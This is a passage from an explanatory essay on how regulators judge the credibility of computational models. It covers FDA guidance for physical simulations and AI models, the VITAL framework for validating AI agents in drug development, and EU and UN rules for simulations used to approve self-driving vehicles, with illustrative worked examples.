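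The name "model risk" is a little misleading. When a webinar participant asked whether this step assesses the model's robustness, Pathmanathan said it does not. An excellent model and a poor one have the same model risk if they play the same part in the same decision. The rating determines how much evidence the developer must collect, and only that evidence can show whether the model is good.

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the standard to one modelling framework in two roles. In the first, a manufacturer validates the simulation with bench tests of an existing plate, then relies on the simulation alone to assess a changed design. In the second, the manufacturer also bench-tests the new plates and uses the simulation as a cross-check. The model has much more influence in the first role, so it needs stronger evidence there.

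V&V 40 divides that evidence into 13 factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists. Five concern verification, including software quality, numerical error and user mistakes. Six concern validation, such as the number of test samples, the range of test conditions and how closely predicted outputs match measured ones. The last two concern applicability, or how well the validation matches the intended use. The developer has to ask whether the tests measured the quantity that matters for the decision and whether the test conditions are relevant to that decision.

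Applicability is separate from accuracy. A simulation may match every bench test of the old rib plate and still be wrong about a new plate with a different thickness or curve. Crater's applicability to Columbia's foam would have been poor, however well it had matched its tests with small projectiles.

For each factor, the developer lists several levels of rigour and chooses one based on the model risk. For test samples, the levels are a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. A medium risk can justify the middle level. When a participant in the FDA's webinar asked about a risk between medium and high, Pathmanathan said the highest of three levels would be the default, but that a developer can argue for any of them.

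Risk therefore determines how much work the developer does, not how accurate the model has to be. Brent Craven, also of the FDA, said that V&V 40 has no quantitative way to score a model's credibility, and that the case for a model often rests on a partly subjective justification. *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) likewise describes the final decision on adequacy as subjective, based on all the evidence and on engineering or clinical judgement.

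### The 2023 guidance and its boundary

V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a developer will validate a model with new, well-controlled bench tests. Such tests suit some questions, such as how much a metal implant heats up inside an MRI scanner, where it would be very difficult to check the model with data from patients. Bench tests are less useful for a model of a patient's heart, and the FDA wrote its guidance partly to cover such cases.

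The guidance recognises eight kinds of evidence:

- checks that the code implements the equations correctly
- the model's fit to the data used for calibration
- validation against bench tests
- validation against animal or clinical data
- validation of a range of simulated patients against data from a real population
- known behaviour that emerges in the model although nobody built it in
- arguments that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible
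- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use

The FDA recommends that every submission cover the code, the numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce the real world. According to Pathmanathan's slides for the webinar (2024), a company can support the last of these with validation or with other evidence, including calibration, emergent behaviour and plausibility. It could therefore follow the recommendation without comparing its model with any independent data. However, Pathmanathan said in the webinar that calibration is often complementary to validation, and the FDA can still reject a submission that relies only on the other evidence.

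Under the guidance, the developer argues twice that the evidence is adequate, once before the tests and once after. Before the tests, the developer can also ask the FDA for feedback on the plan. Arguing twice is useful because a developer who has already said what evidence would be enough will find it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results.

The guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models. The FDA limits it to models based on first principles, "not statistical or data-driven" ones. The earlier draft contained the same exclusion, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. For a hybrid model, the guidance covers only the physical components.

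Pathmanathan acknowledged in the webinar that this boundary is hard to draw. A physical simulation may contain a learned component, and a neural network may be trained on the output of a physical simulation. A company could plausibly present an equation like Crater as either kind of model, because it has both physical inputs and fitted constants.

Pathmanathan, when asked how to assess a hybrid, recommended separating the two parts as far as possible, using the 2023 guidance for the physical part and other FDA resources for the learned part. This is a reasonable start, but it can miss errors that arise when the parts interact. Suppose a neural network estimates the stiffness of a patient's artery, and a physical simulation uses that estimate to predict whether an implant will crack. A 5% error in stiffness may look small in a test of the network but still change the simulation's prediction,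 which only a test of the whole model would show.

### The seven steps for AI models

The FDA issued its draft guidance on AI models in January 2025. The agency said in an announcement that it had received more than 500 drug and biological product submissions with AI components since 2016. The draft covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not those used for drug discovery or for office tasks such as writing a submission.

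The first three steps are the same as in V&V 40, and the FDA illustrates them with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values.

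Step 1 is to define the question of interest. Here, the question is which participants are at low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use, which is that the model's output alone will determine who goes home. Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which the FDA rates as high. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because someone wrongly sent home might have the reaction where nobody can treat it.

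Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants to use a camera and an AI model to check whether the fill level of every vial meets the volume specification. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer will also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

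The rating for Drug B is open to question. Measuring a sample of vials works well for catching a fault that affects a whole batch, such as a badly set pump, but poorly for catching occasional bad vials. If one vial in 1,000 contains too little and the manufacturer measures 50, the chance of finding any bad vials is about 5%. The camera is almost the only check for such faults, so its influence is high. Other evidence reduces a model's influence only if that evidence would catch the same errors. Similarly, if an AI company has staff read 50 of the transcripts scored by an AI judge, the judge is still almost the only check for rare harms.

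In step 4, the sponsor writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, with stricter acceptance criteria for higher risks. In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA. In step 6, the sponsor reports the results and any departures from the plan.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the FDA gives the sponsor five options:

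- add other kinds of evidence, so that the model has less influence
- make the assessment more rigorous or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

The first option can make a model acceptable without improving it. For Drug A, the sponsor might have a doctor review each recommendation, but this would reduce the model's influence only if the doctor had enough information to disagree and sometimes did. The FDA partly addresses this by asking sponsors to evaluate the performance of the human and the model together when a human is involved.

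The two examples end at step 3 because the right activities in step 4 depend on the details of each development programme. The draft therefore does not show how much evidence would be enough for a high-risk model, such as the one for Drug A, or what error rate the FDA would accept.

### Data, performance and maintenance

The FDA distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to set the model's internal weights, tuning data to compare a few trained versions and choose settings, and test data to measure the finished model's performance. The FDA, like engineers, avoids calling tuning "validation."

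The sponsor should explain where the training and tuning data came from, how it processed and divided the data, who or what supplied the labels, and why it chose those data. The data should be relevant, with enough representative participants or manufacturing data, and reliable, meaning accurate, complete and traceable. If the sponsor started from a pretrained model, it should also specify the data used for pretraining. A company that builds on a commercial language model may be unable to do this, and NASA's grades for data pedigree raise the same problem.

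The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data. The FDA suggests, for example, using data from a different clinical trial or health care system, or from different batches of a product. This is more demanding than setting aside a random fifth of one data set, and it fits Camacho's advice that test data should imitate the real application. If any data appear in both development and testing, the sponsor should explain how it used them and why that was appropriate. The sponsor should also report how good the reference method is, because the labels in the test data may be wrong.

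The FDA lets the sponsor choose the performance measures, which may include sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly identifies as having it) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model correctly identifies as not having it). Every estimate should come with a confidence interval.

The interval would matter a lot for Drug A. Suppose the test data cover 2,000 people and 1% of them, about 20, had the dangerous reaction. If the model flags all 20, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% upper limit on the share of cases it misses is still 13.9%. Adding thousands of participants who didn't have the reaction would not reduce that limit, because it depends on the number of people who did.

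The sponsor should also describe the limits and possible biases of its approach, how it checked the code for errors, and how it estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

For models that remain in use, the FDA asks for a maintenance plan that specifies which performance measures the sponsor will monitor, how often, and what would trigger a new test. The camera for Drug B might become less accurate if the manufacturer bought vials with a different tint, even with an unchanged model. Some models also keep learning during use. After a significant change, the manufacturer may have to retrain and retest the model, and it should report changes that affect performance to the FDA in line with existing regulations. A company can also propose in its application which later changes it may make without asking first.

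The guidance was still listed as a draft in the US health department's database in July 2026. In March 2026, its FDA page carried the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation". A final version would not be binding either. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required.

### The two sets of rules compared

| | Physical simulations (2023 guidance) | Learned models (2025 draft) |
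|---|---|---|
| Numerical verification | Checks of the code and an estimate of numerical error | Checks of the code and its calculations |
| Source of structure | Governing equations | Chosen architecture and input features, with relationships learned from data |
| Data requirements | Mainly real-world data to compare with the output | Origin, processing, labels and relevance of training, tuning and test data |
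| Test independence | Validation data independent of the data used to build the model, though other evidence may take the place of validation | Test data independent of training and tuning data, with any overlap explained |
| Uncertainty | Numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use | Confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and the method for estimating the uncertainty of predictions |
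| Change after approval | The nine-step process ends with a report on credibility | Monitoring, triggers for retesting and reports of important changes |

Numerical error gets more attention in physical simulations because computers usually solve the equations approximately, in small steps of time or space. For example, a program could estimate a car's stopping distance by assuming that its speed stays constant during each step. For the dry stop from 30 m/s, 0.5-second steps give 72.0 m and 0.05-second steps give 65.0 m, while the exact answer is 64.3 m. A developer can shorten the steps until the answer barely changes. A trained neural network usually has no such steps. Its comparable errors arise during training, so the FDA asks how the sponsor trained it and suggests repeatability studies.

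The draft asks for more description of a learned model because its structure comes from a different source. A reviewer can check the equations in a physical simulation against a textbook but can't look up the relationships inside a neural network, and the FDA notes that it may be difficult to understand how such a model reaches its conclusions. The agency therefore asks for the model's architecture, its inputs, how the sponsor selected those inputs, and the reason for the approach.

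Data matter more for a learned model than for a physical one because they determine almost everything the learned model does. If the training data contain no elderly patients, the model may have learned nothing useful about them. A physical simulation of an elderly patient's artery may need a new value for the artery's stiffness, but the laws of mechanics it uses still hold.

Independent tests are essential for learned models because a flexible model can memorise its training data, which makes even a perfect fit to those data almost worthless as evidence. A physical simulation with one adjustable parameter can fit only some sets of measurements. If such a simulation of braking fits stops from many different speeds, that gives some support to its equations. This is probably why the FDA counts calibration as evidence for physical simulations. The argument weakens as the number of adjustable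 parameters grows, and a simulation with dozens of them needs an independent test about as much as a neural network does.

How a modeller treats uncertainty depends on what the modeller knows. In a physical simulation, an engineer can vary the load and the strength of the metal within measured ranges and see how much the predicted stress changes. In a learned model, the relationship between input and output is itself uncertain, so errors on test cases are the most direct evidence of its accuracy. A confidence interval around the error rate accounts for the limited number of test cases, but not for changes in the patients or the factory after the test.

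Such changes explain the attention to maintenance, but the contrast depends as much on how people use a model as on how they built it. The FDA notes that assessments of AI evidence for drug decisions typically rely on locked data and on information a model produced at one point in time. It asks for maintenance mainly where a model stays in use. A physical simulation inside a medical device may also be used on new kinds of patients for years. Finn Donaldson, an FDA reviewer, said in the webinar that separate requirements for medical software apply in that case.

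### An extension to AI agents

The draft suits models that take a fixed set of inputs and return a prediction. An AI agent plans a series of steps, looks up information, uses software tools and may pass work to other agents. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for validating such agents in drug development. They work for the drug company AstraZeneca, the chip maker NVIDIA, the clinical research company IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine.

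A comparison of existing regulations and standards found good coverage of intended use, data and monitoring, but weaker coverage of limits on an agent's autonomy, permission to use tools, and the records a reviewer would need to reconstruct its intermediate steps. Testing only the final output can miss important failures. For example, an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial may read the trial's requirements correctly and find accurate records of past recruitment, but fail to pass on the hospitals' current capacity. The ranking would look plausible but be misleading.

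VITAL therefore treats the whole sequence of steps as the thing to validate. Its four layers cover the context and risk, basic controls, tests of the agent's behaviour, and documentation. In the first layer, a team calculates a risk score:

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact)

*A* ranges from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own decision rules over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the multiplier for patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. A score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

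Burugupalli and colleagues start with an agent that analyses patient data to describe how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It plans its own work, so *A* is 8. Its output is easy to reverse and its steps are transparent, but it could affect patients indirectly, so the score is 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, just inside the high category. The framework allows half steps. If the team had chosen 7.5 for *A*, the score would have been 9.4, which is in the moderate category and has lighter evidence requirements.

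This sensitivity is a weakness of the formula, because the autonomy levels only rank agents. Nothing shows that an agent at level 8 is twice as risky as one at level 4. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and invite organisations to adjust them. They also set minimum risk categories for agents that affect patients. A simple retrieval tool used directly in patient care scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which would be low risk, but the minimum raises its category to very high.

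VITAL improves on the FDA's approach in how it treats human review and other controls. In the Drug B example, the other check lowers the model risk from the start. In VITAL, the team first rates the agent without counting any controls, and then has to validate the human review as part of the workflow. This validation matters because a reviewer who sees only the final ranking of hospitals, for instance, may be unable to tell that the agent left out the hospitals' current capacity.

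VITAL draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Burugupalli and colleagues applied it to four kinds of work in clinical trials, which they present as structured demonstrations. These show that a team can fill in the framework, but not that agents which pass later make fewer serious errors. Burugupalli and colleagues say that evaluation should still assess whether different assessors and organisations get reproducible results. As a first test, several teams could rate the same agents independently to see how often they choose the same category.

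## Simulation in the approval of self-driving vehicles

The European Union sets binding conditions on the simulations that makers of self-driving vehicles use as evidence, whereas the FDA only recommends how companies should support their models. A manufacturer in the EU needs type approval, in which a national authority checks a vehicle type against common rules before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and one part deals entirely with the credibility of simulations. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two more sets of rules that cover simulations.

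### Why road tests are not enough

The upper limit for a test without failures, 3/*n*, also applies to kilometres driven. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million km. An automated car would have to drive 300 million km without a fatal crash before its maker could say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h would need about eight and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 474 million km. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times, and it is hard to say how much of the distance driven with earlier versions counts as evidence about the new one.

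Most of that distance would also be uneventful. The most important situations are what the Commission calls critical scenarios, which include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", heavy rain, and low sun that dazzles a camera. A car on a public road encounters these by chance, and its engineers cannot replay a near miss with the other vehicle half a metre closer. They can stage a near miss on a test track with a soft dummy car, but every run takes preparation, and a failed test can damage the vehicle.

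Engineers can simulate the same near miss thousands of times with slightly different gaps, speeds and road surfaces, and repeat the runs after each software update. They can use the real driving software and simulate everything around it. In *Certification of AVs*, a presentation on the approach then being developed at the UN, Balcombe (2020) expected simulation to cover most test scenarios, with track and road tests alongside it.

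Simulation is better at finding failures than at estimating how often they will happen. If a simulated car hits a cyclist at a junction, engineers can stage the same situation on a track and check whether the real car fails too. To estimate a crash rate, they also need to know how often each situation occurs. If other cars cut in sharply half as often in the simulation as on real roads, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true rate, even if the simulated physics is perfect. So 300 million simulated kilometres are not equivalent to the same distance on the road.

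### What the EU requires

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles in three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

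The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026, leaves the conditions for simulations in Part 4 of Annex III as they were in 2022. It adds an annex on valet parking, replaces a diagram and revises a clause on suppliers. EU law had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the amendment prepares for the approval of valet-parking vehicles in unlimited numbers.

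Part 4 applies to the whole "toolchain", the set of simulation tools and models that a manufacturer combines to test its driving system.

| Item | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Management | Describe the changes in each release, record the reviews that accepted it, and store every version that produced data for certification |
| Staff competence | Show why it trusts the team that validates the toolchain and the team that uses it |
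| Input data | Document the validation data and their quality, show that they cover the functions to be simulated, and document the calibration |
| Output data | Trace each result to its simulation set-up, and be able to repeat a run that contains random elements exactly |
| Assumptions and limits | Justify the assumptions, show how they limit the toolchain, and justify the tolerated difference between simulation and reality |
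| Criticality | Consider how severe the harm from an error could be and how much the simulated results influence the driving system |
| Verification | Test the code for numerical and logical flaws, search for inputs that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, and estimate the numerical error |
| Sensitivity analysis | Identify the parameters that affect the results most, and calibrate them by a robust procedure |
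| Validation | Choose scenarios, measures and thresholds, and show that the simulation meets the thresholds when compared with the real world |
| Uncertainty | Quantify the uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins where needed |
| Documentation | Write a "simulation handbook", deliver it with the matching release, and maintain it for as long as the toolchain is in use |

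Much of this resembles NASA's standard, and the criticality assessment combines consequence and influence as NASA and V&V 40 do. Some tools are clear candidates for the full assessment, some are exempt, and the assessor decides about the rest. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on assessing a toolchain's credibility.

The EU rules are stricter than NASA's in some respects. An EU manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty of its results and carry out a sensitivity analysis, both of which NASA leaves optional. It must also aim to separate natural variability from missing knowledge.

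Other parts are vague. The authority is supposed to compare the toolchain's level of quality on each factor with the level required, but Part 4 has no scale for these levels comparable to NASA's scale of 0 to 4. The manufacturer must document its calibration data and its validation data. As in NASA's standard, no clause explicitly requires the two to be different, so the authority would have to notice any overlap and object.

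Under the rule on staff competence, the authority may not "substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Literally, this means the authority must not adopt the manufacturer's opinion in place of its own. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, so the drafters may have meant the opposite, that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer.

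The most demanding requirement is that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the scope of the validation. No finite set of tests can guarantee that. Elsewhere in Part 4, the Commission more realistically says that the assessment defines the "envelope" in which the manufacturer may use the toolchain. This envelope is close to NASA's idea of permissible uses.

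Approval also cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they are relevant to the conditions the vehicle is designed for. In one, a vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. In another, vehicles cut in at different distances and speeds, including some cases in which no car could avoid a collision. The authority chooses the exact combinations of speed, target and road curvature. It could also test the toolchain by asking the manufacturer to simulate these combinations before anyone drives them. Part 4 does not require this, but it would take little extra work and would test the toolchain on data that the manufacturer could not have used for calibration.

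### One cut-in, on a track and in simulation

The Commission gives no worked example of a validation with numbers. All figures in the following one are illustrative.

An automated car approaches a slower car in the next lane. The slower car moves into its path and continues at a constant 12 m/s. The difference between the two speeds is the closing speed, *u*. After a delay *t*, the automated car brakes with deceleration *b* until the speeds match. If the gap at the moment of the cut-in is *d*, then

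smallest gap = *d* − *u*·*t* − *u*²/(2*b*)

The middle term is the distance the car closes before it brakes. The last term is the braking formula from the first section, applied to the closing speed.

The engineers first write down the question of whether the toolchain can show that the car avoids collisions in cut-ins on a dry road at closing speeds of 6 to 10 m/s. They then choose what to compare. The Commission suggests single values such as a detection rate, quantities that change over time such as speed and acceleration, and events such as the start of braking. Here the engineers compare the delay, deceleration and smallest gap.

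The manufacturer sets the tolerance before the track tests. For example, if it counts a simulated cut-in as safe only when the gap never falls below 1 m, it can tolerate an error of 0.5 m in the smallest gap, because an error of that size cannot make a real collision look safe. The manufacturer needs this kind of argument to justify its tolerance under Part 4.

On the track, a remote-controlled dummy car cuts in ten times at each of three closing speeds. Each cut-in starts with a "time to collision" (the time until impact if neither car changes speed) of 2 s. The dummy's movement varies between runs, so the engineers simulate each run using the positions and speeds they measured in it. The table shows averages.

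| Closing speed | Starting gap | Smallest gap on the track | Smallest gap in simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 12 m | 4.20 m | 4.42 m | 0.22 m |
| 8 m/s | 16 m | 4.27 m | 4.60 m | 0.33 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 3.67 m | 4.14 m | 0.47 m |

All three differences are below 0.5 m, so the toolchain passes if the rule applies to averages. But the simulated gap is always too large, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is, and the error grows with the closing speed.

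Ten runs also leave some doubt about the average. If the difference varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the 95% confidence interval at 10 m/s extends from 0.33 to 0.61 m, so the true average difference could exceed the 0.5 m tolerance. The difference in a single run could be nearly 0.9 m, almost the whole 1 m margin. A manufacturer that required the whole interval to lie below 0.5 m would have to fail the toolchain at 10 m/s or do more runs. Under Part 4 the manufacturer chooses the statistical measure, so it can apply the tolerance to either the average or the whole interval, as long as it can justify the choice.

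Once the simulation passes, the manufacturer can simulate thousands of cut-ins with gaps and speeds between those it tried on the track, and use the results in its application. The pass does not cover rain, motorcycles or higher closing speeds. In this example, the errors come from a simulated delay that is 0.02 s too short and simulated brakes that are 3% too strong. At a closing speed of 16 m/s, these errors would make the simulation understate the distance the car needs by 1.0 m, twice the tolerance.

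### Valid parts and a valid whole

The cut-in comparison tests several models at once. A vehicle model calculates how the car moves when the software steers or brakes. Sensor models turn the simulated scene into the camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements that the software receives. An environment model simulates the road, the weather and the other road users.

The vehicle, sensor and traffic models each need a different kind of evidence, because accurate simulated braking doesn't show that the detection software will miss the same pedestrians in simulation as on the road. The vehicle model is usually a physical simulation, which engineers can check by measuring braking and steering on an empty track at several speeds and loads. For the sensor models, they can place the same objects in front of real and simulated sensors and compare how often, and at what distance, the software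 detects them. They have to repeat this comparison in rain and low sun. Some sensor and traffic models are learned from recordings, so the toolchain also has the problems of learned models.

A track test cannot validate the simulated behaviour of other road users. The dummy car follows a programmed path, so the cut-in comparison does not show how sharply real drivers cut in or whether they would speed up to make room. That evidence has to come from observations of real traffic.

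Testing only the complete toolchain is risky because errors in the parts can cancel out. The next table compares a real car with two imaginary toolchains, A and B, again with illustrative figures.

| | Delay | Deceleration | Smallest gap, closing at 8 m/s from 16 m | Smallest gap, closing at 16 m/s from 32 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 0.8 s | 6.0 m/s² | 4.3 m | Collision |
| Toolchain A | 1.0 s | 8.6 m/s² | 4.3 m | 1.1 m |
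| Toolchain B | 0.7 s | 6.3 m/s² | 5.3 m | 0.5 m |

In toolchain A, the simulated delay is too long and the simulated brakes are much too strong. At an initial closing speed of 8 m/s, the two errors cancel and the simulated gap matches the real one. At 16 m/s, the real car hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 5 m/s, while the simulated car stays 1.1 m clear. A separate braking test would have exposed the braking error.

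Toolchain B shows why testing the parts separately is not enough either. Its delay is within 0.1 s of the real value and its deceleration is within 5%. These tolerances sound reasonable, but both errors make the simulated car look safer, and together they hide the same collision. The manufacturer's 1 m margin would catch this error, since a gap of 0.5 m does not count as safe, but it would not catch the error in toolchain A.

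Parts can also affect one another in ways that separate tests miss. When a car brakes hard, its front dips, tilting the camera and radar towards the road. If engineers validated the sensor models only with the car level, the combined simulation may be wrong during hard braking. In what the Commission calls open-loop testing, the software receives a recorded traffic situation that its actions do not affect. In closed-loop testing, the simulated scene responds to the car, so a small error in the car's position can grow by changing what the sensors detect next and what the software then decides.

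The Commission lists four kinds of validation: of individual models, of the vehicle with its environment, of the sensors with their environment, and of the integrated system. A validation may consist of "one or more" of these. Read literally, this lets a manufacturer test only the parts, or only the whole, and so miss either B's error or A's. The authority may run physical tests of the complete toolchain, but it doesn't have to.

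Engineers can locate an error by replacing simulated parts with real ones. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, for example, they connect the real control unit for the brakes to a simulated car. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives on a track or test bed while some or all of the traffic is virtual. If a mismatch disappears when the real car replaces the vehicle model, the vehicle model is the likely cause.

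### The UN rules of June 2026

Countries that want common vehicle rules negotiate them in a UN forum called WP.29. Under a 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's approvals. A 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party, produces global technical regulations that have no direct effect. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and has to notify the forum in writing if it cannot.

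In June 2026 the forum adopted two texts, one under each agreement: UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June, and three abstained, according to the minutes in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a database of documents on vehicle regulation.

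No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the text on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that entry into force would take roughly one month, which conflicts with the six-month objection period.

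UN News reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, "meet strict credibility criteria". The rules therefore cover more than virtual toolchains, the only subject of Part 4 of the EU regulation. The wider scope makes sense because a test track with an unrealistic dummy car can also mislead an assessor.

Section 5.2.1 of the global regulation contains the detailed criteria. A late amendment added paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which, in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, requires manufacturers to "document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations". The EU already required something similar, but the UN wording makes clear that a manufacturer with several toolchains must document each one separately. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that the draft required manufacturers to document estimates of numerical error and explain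 any discrepancy between simulated and real results. rFpro sells driving simulators and has an interest in emphasising such requirements, though they are close to those in the EU text.

GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal by OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, to clarify how long or in what way companies must keep the data from simulation validation. In May 2026, experts noticed that the drafting group had left out the agreed content of this proposal, and they prepared revisions. Without the validation data, an authority that doubts a simulation toolchain after an accident could not check the manufacturer's conclusions.

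The UN rules differ from the EU regulation in other ways:

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Passenger and goods vehicles in three defined uses | Under No. 185, passenger and goods vehicles and some lighter categories, without a list of uses |
| Credibility rules | For virtual toolchains | For test environments, including virtual ones |
| Physical tests at approval | A minimum list that the authority must conduct or witness | Confirmatory tests chosen to suit the vehicle, with track-test rules that apply when such tests are conducted or required |
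| Main basis for the decision | Documents, the manufacturer's safety management and tests | The manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the UN rules rely more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

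This could give simulation more weight than it has in the EU. In an April 2026 proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission explained that an assessor's confirmatory tests may be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. An error in the toolchain would then affect both the manufacturer's evidence and the assessor's check of it, which a confirmatory test on a track would avoid.

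A guidance and interpretation document is supposed to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts consistently. The UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed a revised version in September 2026. It asked for the document to go to the forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries had wanted it sooner, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. If nothing delays No. 185, authorities could receive their first applications about two months before the guidance is adopted.

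### Who should set the tolerance

The Commission sets no numerical accuracy threshold for toolchains. It reasons that driving systems and simulations vary, so the framework must be general enough to fit all of them. The global regulation has no single pass mark for the vehicles either, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Parts suppliers support this approach. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, praises the UN framework as outcome-oriented and "strictly technology-neutral". OICA and CLEPA told the forum that the rules preserve flexibility for innovation.

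US manufacturers are less satisfied, although they supported adoption of the global regulation. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) called the draft's credibility requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could face an open-ended duty to test.

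These two complaints are compatible because the Alliance wants regulators to define the result and let manufacturers choose the method. In its view, the draft prescribes the method without defining the result. Its position also reflects US law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can tell whether they comply. In Europe, an official can reject a manufacturer's justification for a 0.5 m tolerance. Under self-certification, no official has to approve the justification before the car goes on sale, so the manufacturer would decide for itself whether a generous tolerance was acceptable.

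The Alliance doubts that official judgement would solve the problem, because outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess these systems. If they do lack it, letting manufacturers justify their own tolerances is risky in Europe too. An assessor with little experience of simulation will find it hard to tell a manufacturer with years of experience that its tolerance is too loose, and two authorities may accept different tolerances for similar cars.

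Regulators can reply that monitoring will reveal what the assessment missed. EU manufacturers must report every year, and their reports must show that a vehicle's performance in use is consistent with the assessment before its launch. This does test the toolchain, but it is slow to detect rare harms. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 50,000 km a year, they need four years to cover the 300 million km from the earlier example, and the public bears the risk in the meantime. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against treating them as the "definitive validation" of the technology.

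A single numerical threshold would still be a poor solution. In the cut-in example, an error of 0.5 m was tolerable because the manufacturer required a gap of 1 m. The same error would be too large in a car park, where a vehicle may pass within 20 cm of a pillar, and a threshold in metres cannot be applied to a sensor model that outputs a detection rate. Countries can add their own detail, and China has told the UN working party that its national rules will be more detailed than the global text, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But if every country chose its own thresholds, manufacturers would lose much of the benefit of common rules.

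Under the EU's new annex on valet parking, the manufacturer specifies the vehicle's safety distance and maximum speed, but the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Those criteria apply to the vehicle, not the simulator, but authorities could divide decisions about simulation toolchains in the same way.

Regulators could also standardise how manufacturers derive a tolerance without fixing its size. They could require every manufacturer to set the tolerance before the comparison, keep it smaller than the safety margin it protects, use data that played no part in calibration, and apply the tolerance to the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. None of these rules depends on the type of vehicle or simulator, and together they would give the Alliance much of the benchmark it asked for. The interpretation document could recommend them, but it introduces no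 new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the May draft. Manufacturers could therefore still justify weaker rules.

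## Learned simulators of roads and robots

A track test cannot show how real drivers will behave around an automated car, and rules that capture their behaviour are hard to write. A developer can instead train a neural network on recordings of traffic and use it to control the simulated road users. Some robot developers train networks that generate the whole scene as video. Engineers call both kinds of network "world models" because each predicts how the surroundings will change next.

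### How a network learns to simulate

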